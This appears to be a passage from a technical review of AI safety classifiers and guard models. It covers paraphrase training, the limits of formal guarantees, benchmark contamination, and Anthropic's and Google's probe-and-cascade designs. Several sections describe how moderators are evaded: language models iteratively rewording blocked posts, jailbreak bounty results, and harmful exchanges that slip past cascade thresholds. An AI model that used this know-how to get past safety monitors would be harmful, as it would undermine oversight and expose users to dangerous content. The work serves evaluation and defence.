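$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The choice of training target can change whether the model learns to treat an answer as safe. Suppose three paraphrases of an answer have safety scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95. The single high score raises their mean to 0.55, so training towards the mean teaches the model that all three are safe. Their median is 0.40, so training towards the median teaches it that all three are unsafe.

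Pinneri and Louizos use a third option, a skew-aware target. They convert the scores to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and check for a long tail on one side. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, about 0.35 here. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, slightly towards the unsafe side.

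| Target | Scores 0.30, 0.40, 0.95 | Scores 0.05, 0.60, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55, safe | 0.45, unsafe |
| Median | 0.40, unsafe | 0.60, safe |
| Skew-aware | 0.35, unsafe | 0.65, safe |

The method makes verdicts more consistent, but the right-hand column shows that it can also make them less accurate. If the answer is harmful, the guard model labelled it correctly in only one of the three wordings, and the skew-aware target trains the model to get that one wrong too.

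The skew-aware target worked best overall. In relative terms, average accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels, rose by about 2.5% (1.6 percentage points) with the skew-aware target and fell by about 1% with the mean or the median. Training towards the mean often produced the fewest flips, but mainly by raising safety scores, and a model that rated every reply safe would have no flips.

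The table below shows the results with the skew-aware target, with the original answers divided at a safety score of 0.5.

| Guard model | Flips, originals rated unsafe | Flips, originals rated safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
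| Granite Guardian 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Pinneri and Louizos report an overall reduction of about 58%. That figure weights the unsafe, uncertain and safe groups equally, regardless of how many answers each contains, and training can move answers from one group to another. By the simpler division in the table, the average flip rate among answers rated unsafe fell from 68% to 45%, a reduction of about a third.

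Flips among answers rated safe became more common in five of the six models. The rates are still low, but far more answers may be rated safe than unsafe. If 950 of 1,000 answers were rated safe, ShieldGemma 2B's total number of flips would rise from about 40 to 51. ShieldGemma's accuracy also stayed below 50%, so greater consistency did little to improve its ratings.

The improvement partly carried over to styles not used in training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. The average flip rate for clearly unsafe answers in these styles fell from 48% to 23%. The rate for uncertain answers stayed above 50% in every model. These styles are natural variations, and the researchers did not test the trained models against people deliberately trying to get past them.

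Training also affected calibration, which is how well a score matches the actual chance of being right. The calibration error fell by about a third for the Llama Guard models, but it rose from 0.05 to 0.09 for Granite Guardian 2B and from 0.09 to 0.13 for the 8B version. A company would need to check its thresholds again after training. Adjusting the scores without retraining doesn't stop rewording from flipping verdicts. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds value by the same positive number. This never moves a value across 0, so at a threshold of 0.5 every flip remains.

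### Adding paraphrases to labelled training data

A more common approach is to add paraphrases of labelled examples to the training data, each with the label of its original. With a human label of "harmful", training would push the scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.70 all down towards 0. The labels protect against the error that can occur in self-supervised training, but people have to supply them. A paraphrase that has lost the harmful meaning of its original will also be labelled wrongly.

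Developers therefore have to filter the paraphrases. *DeBERTa-ConPara* kept those with a similarity score of at least 0.85, because a lower threshold let in texts with changed meanings and a higher one removed useful variety. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), training on texts paraphrased once made a detector of AI-assisted writing much more robust, but adding texts paraphrased twice helped little further.

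The two approaches can also work together. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models, which score the quality of chatbot answers, both to match human scores and to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The benefits extended to other kinds of text changes. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found only limited gains from training for similar scores on paraphrases, so they left paraphrases out of their combined training method. Their attacks searched for changes that would fool the model, which is a much harder test than a fixed set of transformations.

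Paraphrasing existing examples may not remove a cue that comes from the way developers collected the data. WildGuard's training data would still contain no harmful replies with refusal phrases, because a paraphrased refusal is still a refusal. Feng and colleagues found that two guard models trained on data from Aegis2 relied much less on this cue. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe replies that explain risks, offer other help or change the subject. In existing models, they switched off the internal components most responsible for the reliance on this cue, which reduced the failures by about 79% and largely preserved performance on unaltered text.

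### What a formal guarantee covers

These tests can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such proofs for classifiers of toxic text. A classifier based on a language model first turns a text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation $h$. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$ and converts the sum to a score. A high score again means that the text is classed as harmful.

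The researchers collected the representations of 10,000 known toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each number. (They first rotated the axes so that the box fitted more tightly.) Because the final layer is so simple, the lowest score in the whole box is always at one corner:

$$s_{\min} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)\Big)$$

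If this score is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box. For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, with weights of 2 and $-1$, $b = -1$, and a threshold of 0.5. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, the lowest score is 0.27, at the corner (1, 2), where the sum is $-1$, so the proof fails. If the second number ranges only from 0 to 0.5, the lowest score is 0.62 and the proof succeeds.

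Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. None passed with either one large box or several smaller ones. A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous text exists, because the worst corner may not correspond to any text. But some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored well below the threshold, as low as 0.002. Any box containing such a text must fail, so ordinary testing would have exposed the same weakness.

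They also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the toxic representations and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts in the test set. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, not recall. On 100 real toxic texts, the Llama classifier caught all of them and the BERT classifier caught 86.

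Even a successful proof would not cover every rewording of a toxic text. It covers only the final layer, so it applies to a paraphrase only if the language model places that paraphrase inside the box. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation of a text $x$, $P(x)$ the set of all its paraphrases and $R$ the region covered by the proof. A guarantee against rewording would also require

$$\Phi(x') \in R \quad \text{for every } x' \in P(x)$$

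Nobody can list every paraphrase of a text, and "same meaning" has no mathematical definition that would let a proof cover them all. The boxes in the experiment also missed many toxic texts in their original wording. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had set aside, and several smaller boxes together contained at most 28%. Larger boxes would include more paraphrases, but they would also include more harmless texts and make the proof harder.

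A screening system can guarantee that no forbidden output gets through by blocking everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for rules that no program can decide in every case, any system with this guarantee must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof assumes outputs of unlimited length. With a fixed length limit, a perfect filter can exist in principle, but its developers would still need a way to decide which texts are harmful.

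## Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

Since no proof covers every rewording, developers must rely on tests. Most use a fixed test set, a list of labelled texts that stays the same for every classifier. A high score on such a list can overstate robustness because the texts may resemble the classifier's training data, which makes them easier to classify than the messages users will send later. A fixed set also doesn't test whether a blocked user could get past the classifier by revising a message and trying again.

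### Test texts that resemble the training data

Suppose a developer building a filter for mild insults collects insults from a gaming forum and harmless comments from a recipe site, then sets aside a tenth of each for testing. A filter that had learned only to tell gaming talk from cooking talk would get nearly every test comment right, but it might miss most insults in a parents' group.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect with 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Fomin trained activation probes on four language models and first tested them on prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin then retrained the probes with each dataset left out in turn and tested them on the omitted dataset. The table gives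 the AUC for both kinds of test.

| Model that the probe reads | Same datasets as in training | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probe on Qwen 3.5 2B therefore ranks about 1 pair in 500 in the wrong order on familiar datasets, but about 1 pair in 6 on left-out ones.

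A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the safety classifiers could have used the dataset as a shortcut. Fomin doesn't claim that this shortcut explains the whole gap, because disabling 14 suspicious features barely changed the AUC. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. The safety classifiers tested were simple probes, and guard models with broader training may depend less on the source of a text.

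*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, were nearly identical to others in the set. A classifier that catches one of these prompts will probably catch its near-copies too, so the set contains fewer separate tests than its size suggests.

Developers can check for overlap by finding the closest training text to each test text. If $e(x)$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text $x$, and $T$ is the training data, the overlap of a test text $t$ is

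$$\text{overlap}(t) = \max_{r \in T} \cos\big(e(t), e(r)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. *StepGuard* (2026) reports this check for a guard that monitors AI agents. Near-copies of the test instructions seemed unlikely to explain the guard's results, although the descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. According to the paper, similarity alone cannot show whether an overlap improved the score.

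Outsiders can't run this check without the training data. Feng and colleagues point out that the makeup of the training data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is not public. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the number of training samples (over 1.19 million) and their languages, but doesn't list the sources of the original prompts.

The same document shows how the choice of settings can raise an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0 on seven public sets of English prompts. It scores 99.5 and 100 on two of them, where, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, many guard models are already close to the maximum. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that flags borderline prompts and a loose mode that lets them through, and the average uses whichever mode did better on each set. A company has to choose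 a mode before it knows the right answers. The average is 86.2 with the strict mode throughout and 86.3 with the loose mode.

Wrong labels can instead make a classifier look worse than it is. HaloGuard's developers reviewed its apparent errors against their own policy and attributed some of them to bad labels. But reviewing only the errors can raise a score and not lower it, so a fair correction would also look for cases where the classifier agreed with a wrong label.

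### Young's test with new prompts

Young compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy counts correct decisions on both harmful and harmless prompts, and about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share of the test, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts.

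Young doesn't give recall separately for the two groups, but the other published figures are enough to estimate it. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
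| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell almost as steeply as its accuracy. But Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so most of its 26-point fall in accuracy comes from the groups' different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 for the smallest fall in accuracy, but it misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts, and in 11.1% of cases it answered a harmful prompt instead of giving a verdict.

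It is less clear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on the new prompts. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data, a problem known as contamination, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder, because Young made them less explicit and set the requests in plausible professional contexts. Karne's results show that indirect wording alone can cause a drop this large. Isolating the effect of contamination would require new prompts as explicit as the public ones. The small sample matters less, because the margin of error of about 8 points is far smaller than the drop.

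*NodeSyn* (2026) reports that one guard model missed 13.7% of human-written queries about self-harm but 56.4% of newly generated queries on the same subject. The reason for the gap is again unclear. The NodeSyn method was designed to generate queries that draw unsafe answers from chatbots, so the new queries may have been harder to recognise.

### Users who revise a blocked text

New test texts solve the first problem but not the second, because they still don't change when a classifier blocks them. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive test of 13 moderation models, including seven leading general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. They used 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, sorted into 229 clusters of similar posts. The posts contained unwanted advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography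 or spam. Another language model revised them over twelve rounds in response to the moderators' decisions.

As before, an evasion must keep its harmful meaning, which a judging model checks here. For each post, $b$ is 1 if it passes the moderator and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the judging model's score, from 0 to 1, for how recognisable the original harm remains. With $n$ posts,

$$\text{evasion rate} = \frac{\text{number of posts with } b = 1 \text{ and } c \geq 0.5}{n}$$

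For example, a tester might revise five mild insults with these results:

| Revised insult | Passes the filter ($b$) | Meaning score ($c$) | Counts as an evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | No |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | No |

The evasion rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Insult C doesn't count because it had lost most of its sting.

Jian and colleagues also gave the original posts to the seven leading models, which shows how much of the final rate comes from the revisions.

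| Moderation model | Original posts missed | Evasion rate after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

On average, the models ended up missing altered versions of at least two-thirds of the posts they had caught in their original form. Most of the increase in evasions came in the early rounds. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by about 5 points on the fixed test, but this lead disappeared once the posts could change.

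Abusive posts had the lowest average evasion rate, at 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography. This fits the earlier point that an insult stops working if its target can't recognise it.

Reusing successful revisions as a new test set only partly solves the problem. The researchers took 1,000 finished revisions aimed at each of three moderators and gave them to the other two. Between 49% and 55% counted as evasions, compared with 72% to 77% against their original target. Those rates are still high, but a company that tested its filter only on old revisions aimed at other filters would underestimate what a persistent user could do.

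### How much weight the 80% figure can bear

Every post had passed a platform's moderation before a user reported it, so the posts were not a typical sample of harmful content. This helps explain why the leading models missed 38.4% of them unaltered. *Poly-Guard* (2025), by contrast, alters only examples that all five of its guard models catch in their original form. Its miss rate therefore starts at zero, and it leaves out the texts that are hardest for guard models to catch. Neither approach estimates how often altered messages get through in ordinary traffic.

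EvoHarmBench also takes all its posts from Chinese platforms, and the available disguises depend on the language and on what a platform's readers understand. The test has no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The moderators gave a short reason for each decision, which may be more than a real platform tells a blocked user. Real users also risk losing their accounts if they keep trying.

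The judging model made mistakes in both directions. People checked 438 revised posts that had passed moderation. They agreed with the judge on 228 of the 272 it had labelled still harmful, but found that 128 of the 166 it had rejected were also harmful. Jian and colleagues therefore call their evasion rates a conservative lower bound, but this doesn't follow for the seven leading models. If the judge made the same share of mistakes there, only about 67 of the 80 points would be real evasions. Its wrong rejections could add at most about 15 points, and only if every remaining post had got past the moderator. On these assumptions, the true average lies between about 67% and 83%.

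The largest uncertainty comes from the choice of model to revise the posts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the evasion rate was 73.0% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised the posts, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly refused the task, added warnings or wrote versions that complied with the rules. Part of the difference may also come from the meaning check, because the model that revised the posts in each run also did that check.

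Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before anyone changed them. Revision by Qwen3-32B therefore got barely more posts past Gemini than leaving them alone, and revision by GPT-5.5 got far fewer past. A real user would keep any original that already passed. The 12.3% that Gemini missed after GPT-5.5's revisions reflects GPT-5.5's refusal to help and is not evidence that Gemini is a robust moderator.

Extra training on moderation data did little to reduce evasion. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful, from the same five categories. The evasion rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but it rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The training may have improved performance on unaltered posts, but the researchers published those figures only for the seven leading models. The experiment used a small,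 fixed collection, so training on revisions that evaded detection might still help more.

### The much lower rates for GuardrailAgent

A second test with revised texts produced far fewer evasions. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens prompts with two checks before a chatbot answers. The first compares the prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, the second compares the prompt with summaries of jailbreak strategies from 30 research papers. The researchers had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, until the first check no longer flagged them.

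Of these prompts, 232 (16.1%) passed the first check, 48 (3.3%) also passed the second, and 20 (1.4%) then drew a harmful answer from the chatbot. The rewording had made the prompts less effective, since 6.9% of the originals had passed both checks and 4.9% had drawn a harmful answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that making prompts look less like known jailbreaks may also remove what makes them work. An attacker could send the original prompts instead, so the 1.4% underestimates the risk even on this test set.

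EvoHarmBench revised prompts in response to the whole moderator's decision. The GuardrailAgent test revised them only in response to the first check, and not when the second check blocked a prompt or the chatbot refused. The 3.3% is therefore evidence that a prompt designed to pass one check often fails the other, but it does not measure how well the system would withstand someone who kept revising until they got a harmful answer.

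| | Jian and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Posts written for people to read | Jailbreak prompts written for a chatbot |
| Revisions aimed at | The whole moderator | The first of two checks |
| Success means | Passing with the harmful meaning intact | Passing both checks (3.3%) or drawing a harmful answer (1.4%) |
| Success with original texts | 38.4% | 6.9% or 4.9% |
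| Success with revised texts | 80.3% | 3.3% or 1.4% |
| False-positive rate | Not measured | 1.6% |

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. A revised post only has to make sense to a reader, but a jailbreak prompt also has to work on the chatbot. Strong refusals by the chatbot are unlikely to explain the low rates, because Chang and colleagues deliberately chose chatbots with weak safeguards.

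Familiar test data may also partly explain GuardrailAgent's results on unaltered prompts. Two of the tested jailbreak templates come from a collection that also supplied some of its stored prompts, and the system caught every prompt based on those two templates. With the same chatbot, it caught only 76% and 78% of the prompts from two attacks that revise each prompt in response to the chatbot's answers. The system had some information even about these attacks, because its strategy summaries cover the papers that introduced them.

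### What a credible robustness claim should state

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. The institute designed the plan to cover different kinds of misuse and hopes it will lead to common standards. The tests described here suggest that a robustness claim should include several details, whatever process a company follows.

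A claim of robustness should report recall and the false-positive rate for the same settings, including the threshold, the mode and the instructions given to the guard model. In Young's study, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions. The developer should choose these settings before seeing the test results.

Readers also need to know where the test texts came from, whether the developer checked them against the training data, and how many were genuinely different. For a recall of $p$ on $n$ independent texts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

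$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a recall of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points for 145 harmful texts and 3.5 points for 600. Near-copies in the test set make the real margin wider, because this calculation assumes that the texts are independent.

A robustness claim based on an adaptive test should state who or what revised the texts, how many attempts were made on each text, what feedback the reviser received and which parts of the system the revisions targeted. Any filter will look strong if the rewriting program refuses to revise the texts, and skilled people, such as those who red-team biology and chemistry classifiers, may find weaknesses that a program misses. The claim should also give the miss rate for the original texts, explain how the testers selected those texts, and state who checked that the revisions kept the original meaning and how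 often that check was wrong.

For the mild-insult filter, such a claim could still be short: "At a threshold of 0.7, the filter flagged 5% of 2,000 harmless comments and caught 75% of 600 insults. All the comments and insults were written by people after the filter's training ended and were checked for near-copies. Ten paid testers then revised each insult up to ten times, told only whether it had passed the filter. By the end, 45% of the insults had passed in a form that two independent readers still found insulting."

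## Reading the answer together with the prompt

Paid outsiders have tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, revising any attempt that a classifier blocked. The first version checked the prompt and the answer separately. Later versions check them together, and the newest also uses the chatbot's internal state. The test results give a rough idea of how much these changes helped.

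### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. Its training data comes from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. For a tutoring bot, the rules might allow explaining how essays are structured and forbid writing a complete one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Language models turn the rules into training examples in four steps:

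1. A model without safety training writes questions in every allowed and forbidden category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. A second model removes accidental refusals.
3. Automatic rewriting adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Another model writes new jailbreaks based on descriptions of known techniques.

The researchers also added harmless questions from contractors to keep the false-positive rate down. If a new kind of misuse appears, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

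Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data, one that reads the prompt and one that reads only the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

The classifiers cut the share of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The test set was fixed, although it included types of attack absent from the training data. The 4.4% may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives.

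About 183 active participants had already spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a stricter prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. None found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. When Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training or classifiers, only about 16% drew a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. Many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it through. The classifiers reduced the 16% to 0.5%, a smaller improvement than if every prompt had worked without them.

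In February 2025, 339 participants then tried to break the more practical version in a public challenge, in more than 300,000 chats. It withstood their attempts for five days. By the end of the week, four of them had obtained answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Later tests by Anthropic showed that a prompt and its answer can each look harmless when a classifier reads them separately, which is a more general weakness.

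### The exchange classifier

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is Colin a good cook?" and it replies, "Only if you like charcoal." The question is harmless, and the reply on its own is just a remark about charcoal, so a filter for mild insults needs to read both to detect the insult to Colin.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. It then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot generates them, with the prompt still in its context. The classifier stores its calculations for text it has already read, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

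The change required no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier. But screening took about 50% more computation, since a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

An exchange classifier can catch a harmful prompt that input screening misses, but only after the chatbot has started to answer, so the user may already have seen part of the answer. The surrounding software must also stop the answer once it is flagged. In the first bounty programme, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

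### Reducing the cost with a cascade

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade of two exchange classifiers, a small one followed by a larger one that decides whether to block. (OpenAI's cascades use a first stage that sorts messages by topic.) If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $r$ of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

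$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the new second-stage classifier already used a third as much compute as the old one.

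Since the first stage only escalates, it can use a low threshold without annoying users. If it escalates 10% of harmless messages and the second stage flags 0.5% of those, the false-positive rate is 0.05%. Recall also depends on both stages:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{first stage escalates}) \times P(\text{second stage flags} \mid \text{escalated})$$

If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 98% of those, overall recall is 93%. A better second stage could not raise recall above 95%, because it never receives the exchanges that the first stage misses. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests.

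### A probe that reads the chatbot's internal state

The first stage accounted for most of the cascade's computation, so the next step was to replace it with an activation probe. As the chatbot generates an answer, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe reuses these numbers, so it adds little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

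Anthropic's probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, then

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The sum $z_t$ is a logit, another name for log-odds, and a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

A single odd token could produce a high logit and stop a harmless answer. During training, the probe therefore averages the logits of the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

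$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2, that token alone would score 0.9997, but the average of all 16 logits is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. When the probe is in use, it instead combines each new logit with a running average, so it has to store only one number.

*Latent Undertow* found that averaging also protects against typos. When messages had about three typos each, mostly near the end, the recall of a probe that read only the last position fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A probe that averaged the last 16 positions lost only 0.9 percentage points. Averaging helped less when every second word contained a typo, and the averaging probe then lost 4.5 points.

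The second change is to training. Two replies to the question about Colin might both start, "I have eaten at Colin's twice, and". One continues "I'd gladly go back" and the other "the second time was for a bet". Only the second reply is an insult, but the training labels apply to whole replies, so the same opening is labelled harmless in one and harmful in the other. Ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 0.5. The probe should give the opening a low score and raise it only when the insult appears.

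Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. If $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong score, $y$ the label and $T$ the number of tokens, the loss that training reduces is

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits (it isn't a threshold in this formula). Anthropic used $\tau = 1$. The table applies the formula to the insulting reply, with invented logits and only four positions.

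| Part of the reply | Smoothed logit | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have eaten" | −4 | 4.02 | 0.1% |
| "at Colin's twice," | −4 | 4.02 | 0.1% |
| "and the second time" | −2 | 2.13 | 0.7% |
| "was for a bet" | 3 | 0.05 | 99.2% |

With equal weights, the average penalty would be 2.55, mostly for correctly treating the opening as harmless. With the new weights it is 0.07, so training would change the probe little. In a harmless reply, a single confident false alarm would get nearly all the weight and a large penalty, which suits a system in which one flag can end the answer.

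The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose attempts they had never used for training. At the same refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe let fewer attacks through than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The test set was also fixed, so the testers could not adapt their attacks to the probe.

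### Combining the two scores

The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings of the same jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, so combining their scores reduces the number of attacks that get through. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a first threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

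$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table shows how this works for three invented exchanges. In these examples, the system escalates an exchange when the probe's logit is above −1 and blocks it when the final logit is above 0.

| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 3 | 1.08 | Blocked |
| B | 2 | −3 | −0.25 | Allowed |
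| C | −3 | Not used | −3 | Allowed |

In exchange A, the classifier catches something for which the probe's score was inconclusive. In exchange B, it clears what was probably a false alarm. Exchange C shows the drawback of the cascade, because the exchange never reached the classifier. If the classifier had given it a logit of 4, the combined logit would have been 0.15 and the system would have blocked it.

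Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or roughly 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The formula for average compute explains most of the roughly eightfold reduction that Anthropic reports. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the average is about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade.

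*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that such a cascade works. The system, built at Google DeepMind, screens prompts for cyberattacks. It uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. Passing 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. The experiment covered only prompts, so it supports the cascade but not the exchange classifier.

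Google's probes also had trouble with long prompts, because averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage. For example, if 10 tokens have a logit of 6 and the other 990 have a logit of −2, the average is −1.92. One of Google's solutions is to average over windows of 10 tokens and take the highest average, which would be 6 here if those 10 tokens were next to each other. But a longer prompt has more windows, so it has more chances of a false alarm.

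### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare the separate classifiers, the single exchange classifier, the first cascade and the final system by counting serious vulnerabilities. A serious vulnerability is a method that got answers to at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The intervals in the table are additional calculations, not figures from the paper.

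| System | Screening cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

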